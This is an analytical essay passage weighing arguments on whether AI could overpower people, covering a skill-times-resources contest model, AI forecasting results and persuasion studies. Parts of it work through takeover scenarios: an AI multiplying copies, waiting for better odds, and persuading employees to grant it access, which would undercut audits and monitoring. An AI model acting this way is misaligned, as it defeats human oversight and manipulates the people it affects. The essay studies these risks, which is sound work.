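Progress in AI has weakened Barak and Edelman's premise about reinforcement learning more than their other premises. They wrote that the method had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to teach models to reason and to write software, and the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is much less than the years a corporate strategy takes, but the difficulty of learning from distant rewards hasn't limited models to short tasks.

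The boundary between tools and agents has also become less clear. In 2022, AI coding programs suggested the next few lines of code. In 2026, according to The Korea Times, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. A person still accepts the work, but it is hard to call the system a mere tool.

The same progress supports their prediction that AI would be strongest at work people can evaluate once it is finished. For example, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Models have done much worse at work that requires judgment, such as designing useful new tests of AI.

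AI has recently caught up with skilled people at forecasting, which is the most relevant evidence on Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos. The argument doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2022, and no result in mathematics or coding refutes it.

### Skill times resources

In a simple model of how intelligence and resources might combine, each side's strength is its skill multiplied by its resources, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If people have a skill of 1 and resources of 1,000, their strength is 1,000. An AI with ten times the skill and a thousandth of the resources has a strength of 10, so it wins about 1% of the time.

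| AI's skill | AI's resources | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91% |

In this model, ten times the resources help exactly as much as ten times the skill. If the AI doubles its resources seven times, by earning money or running more copies of itself, its chance rises from 1% to 56%. If people instead give the original AI authority over a tenth of their resources, its chance rises to 53%, although it is no more intelligent than before.

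AI tools improve people's chances. If the tools make people five times as skilled, the AI in the last row wins 67% of the time instead of 91%. If they make people ten times as skilled, the chances are even. These figures illustrate Barak and Edelman's argument, which assumes that the tools continue to serve their users' goals.

A 1% chance of success is also less reassuring if the AI can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But people would probably notice a failed attempt and respond, so the attempts wouldn't be independent. An AI that understood this might wait until its chances were better.

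The numbers depend on the assumption that doubling skill helps as much as doubling resources. If we square the skill before multiplying, the AI's 1% becomes 9%, and if we take the square root instead, it becomes 0.3%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer surely varies between contests. In odds chess, the material advantage that made up for a difference in skill depended on how long the players had to think. The model also treats resources as a single quantity, although an army may not help in a lawsuit.

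## Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction on forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This prediction rests on much the same doubt as Barak and Edelman's, but is easier to check.

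Forecasting and persuasion would both help in a conflict. A side that forecasts better can prepare earlier, and a side that can persuade its opponents to help needs few resources of its own.

The prediction is hard to refute. AI would have to beat trained people by a meaningful margin, and Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident that it wouldn't beat teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. Beating the general public, or only matching a trained team, wouldn't be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a margin would be meaningful, and they weren't sure how to treat two well-known human weaknesses. Forecasters are often badly *calibrated*. For example, events they call 80% likely might happen only 70% of the time. Persuaders lose patience, so an AI that never tires may win just by carrying on.

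People lose to machines at chess largely because people calculate too slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They say that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

### How much room is left

*Headroom* is the gap between today's best performance and the best possible performance. Suppose each event on a long list has a 70% chance of happening, and nobody can find out more than that. A forecast's *Brier score* is the square of its distance from the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

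| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. Someone who always says 60% averages 0.22, so no rival, however intelligent, can beat that person by more than 0.01. Such a small difference is also hard to distinguish from luck. The two forecasters would have to answer about 340 independent questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error.

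But the 70% depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose that half of these events have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and that anyone who reads enough local news can tell which are which. Such a reader averages 0.17, and the possible improvement over the person who says 60% grows from 0.01 to 0.05. What a forecaster takes for randomness may therefore be a lack of information. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes how its program read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A person could do this too, but seldom has time to do it for every question.

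People have also underestimated how much forecasting could improve before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of *superforecasters*, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Anyone who had assumed that ordinary forecasters were at the limit would have underestimated it by 240 days.

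Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much better than the superforecasters anyone could be. His Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* begins with the case that there is very little room for improvement. Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for box office takings. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable by using salary caps and other rules to even out the teams. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about world events, professionals improve on simple guessing by 0.13 Brier points, about three times as much as the markets did for football.

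Alexander then uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will stop at about 56. If its lead over people matches the best human team's lead over ordinary professionals, it will stop at about 65. An analogy with chess suggests it will stop at 85. When a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, forecasters with these three scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

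These figures are very rough, and Alexander says some of the arithmetic relied on AI, but they still help clarify what "meaningfully" means. If a bet costs 50 cents and is worth 54, the buyer expects a profit of 8%, which is a lot for a trader who can repeat it every day. For a general deciding whether to launch a single attack, the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of success would rarely change the decision.

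### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs the comparison that comes closest to testing the forecasting claim. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions. Metaculus says the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that it doesn't choose bots that were just lucky on the shared ones. It then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

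The spring 2026 questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15 and how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Others covered geopolitics and elections, but the combined result for all the questions only partly tests a prediction about geopolitics.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 70%, and the event happens, the bots get −15. If it doesn't happen, they get +29, because they gave that outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 30%. Over many events with a true probability of 70%, the bots would average about −2.2.

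Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the professionals were far ahead of the bots, and their lead seemed to be growing. A year later, that lead had almost disappeared. A gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, while a gap of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one percent more.

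The summer result is a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the bots and the professionals were equally good. Its *p*-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. So the bots could have been a little better than the professionals, or worse by more than the team in the example that said 60% when the truth was 70%.

In the spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and the nine multiple-choice ones (−5.02), and ahead on 21 numerical ones (+3.47). Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to conclude much from.

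The best individual forecasters are still people. When Wilson ranked everyone separately for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. So an AI probably wouldn't gain much by running thousands of copies of a mediocre forecaster.

### The Cup and ForecastBench

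On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth in the contest, which is open to people and programs. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and whether any American state would restrict data centres. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning program in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

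Progress there was fast too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own leading bots came 37th, 23rd and 33rd in the three previous cups, though an outside company's program had already come third in the spring.

The Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and they compete as individuals. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, even though it was written by someone who works for one of the competitors.

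A third test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on these by May. Others come from prediction markets and often concern unique events. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these market questions.

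The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a different objection, that an AI which follows market prices will move with the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but *The copier line* gives the objection some support. It reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore reach the superforecasters' level on market questions largely by copying the price, but that won't help in a dispute that nobody is betting on.

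Good Judgment also refers to a large lead for the professionals on Metaculus. They had one in 2025, but not in either season of 2026.

The forecasting prediction, as worded, still stands. AI has caught up with trained teams, but no result so far shows that it has meaningfully overtaken them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, lists the claims about forecasting and persuasion among predictions that are already false or soon will be, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the forecasting claim is false. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but the comparison with professionals supports only "equals".

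We can't predict what happens next from the sudden improvement, because both sides expected AI to get better until it reached the human level. If people are near the limit, AI's scores will now level off. Alexander gave about a 70% chance that they will instead rise far above the best people's scores. A few more seasons of the same comparison should give a good indication of which will happen, as long as they include enough questions to detect a small lead.

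Several kinds of forecasting remain largely untested. The Cup covers only forecasts up to four months ahead, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. Alexander also includes *conditional* forecasts among these, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. A side in a conflict needs conditional forecasts most, because to choose a plan it must ask what would happen if it followed that plan. They are harder to score, since we see only the result of the plan someone chose.

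Top forecasters already use AI for research, so when bots tie with professionals, some of those professionals may have had help from AI.

Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones, they are faster and cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If a dispute raised 500 questions in a week, the side using AI could afford good forecasts for all of them, while the side relying on superforecasters would have to choose a handful. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted how accurate AI would be on each question, but the outcome of a conflict also depends on how many questions each side can answer in time.

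### Changing minds

Irreducible error supports the forecasting claim much better than the persuasion claim. A forecaster can't do better than the true probability, but no similar number limits a persuader. Most people refuse to hand their savings to a stranger, but a better argument or a more convincing lie might overcome their reasons. Persuasion may still have a limit, but we can't work out where that limit is from the randomness in the world.

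Most experiments have measured whether people change their stated opinions, which they can do without giving anything up. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. That means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without the details, there was no clear difference between GPT-4 and people.

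In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger study, with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a short written message from the same AI, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. When the researchers combined everything that made the models more persuasive, the average shift was about 16 points, and about 26 among those who had disagreed at first. The most effective technique was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

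This study shows how far AI can move opinions, but it didn't include human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people. The same is true of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. In their experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

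In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies that compared how persuasive language models and people are, with about 17,000 participants in total. The average difference was close to zero. Many of these studies tested written messages or older models, so the result is better evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024 than about those of late 2026.

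AI is therefore at least about as good as ordinary people at changing opinions, and better in some conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor made no prediction about this task.

### From a quiz to self-harm

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. The study had 1,242 participants, some of whom took an online quiz and could earn a bonus for accuracy. While they decided, a persuader chatted with them and argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for persuading them.

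| Persuader | Success when arguing for the right answer | Success when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid participants | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one because people who accepted a wrong answer lowered their own earnings. The model, which dates from 2024, succeeded about ten percentage points more often than the human persuaders did. Some of these quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the figures overstate how many people the model and the human persuaders each convinced.

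If we take the prediction literally, a quiz taker who loses a bonus has acted against their own interest, and the experiment counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. It doesn't refute them, because the human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no training. An experienced salesperson or a professional fraudster might have done better than both the AI and these persuaders.

The stakes were also small, and the quiz takers thought they were helping themselves. Many fraud victims make the same mistake, so the experiment is relevant to deception. It is much weaker evidence about getting people to do what they *know* will hurt them, such as giving a stranger the password to their employer's computers when they expect to be fired for it. Someone with that much to lose can also wait a day and ask a colleague, whereas people can check very little during a short quiz.

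Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized earlier tests on these grounds. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, researchers asked some participants only whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. Others could give up a £20 bonus, but it went to charity, and people often give to charity without any persuasion. The researchers said they were measuring the models' abilities, not doing social science. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to most newer studies. But a lack of realistic tests supports neither side. Experimenters can't let an AI talk people into ruining themselves, so the part of the prediction that matters most for a conflict may stay untested until someone tries it outside a laboratory.

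Patience could matter more here than skill. Suppose an AI and a human fraudster each succeed with one target in 1,000. A human who talks to 20 people a day succeeds about once every 50 days, while an AI that holds a million conversations at once succeeds about 1,000 times on the first day. Narayanan and Kapoor left open whether limited patience should count, but the targets would lose their money either way.

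### What the authors argue now

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument has changed less than AI has. In a July 2026 talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that their framework was still correct and would remain so unless the trend broke, for example if AI began to improve itself.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and set out their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For example, even if AI finds new drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks where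 a computer can check the answer. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

This argument does not depend on a limit to forecasting. Even if AI far surpassed every human forecaster, slow institutions could still be the bottleneck, because a government can ignore excellent forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor would find the claim about persuasion harder to give up than the one about forecasting. In 2025 they argued that people could control advanced AI with audits, monitoring and restricted access, and that this would be much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. Each of these methods relies at some point on a person who can say no, so an AI that could reliably persuade those people would weaken all of them.

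Kapoor and colleagues now want society to rely on many defences, with more attention to resilience. Some of these defences would work even against a very good persuader. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee to grant it access, requiring two employees to agree reduces its chance to 1%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.1%, provided they decide independently. Its chance would be higher if the same argument worked on all of them, or if the first employee to give in helped persuade the others.
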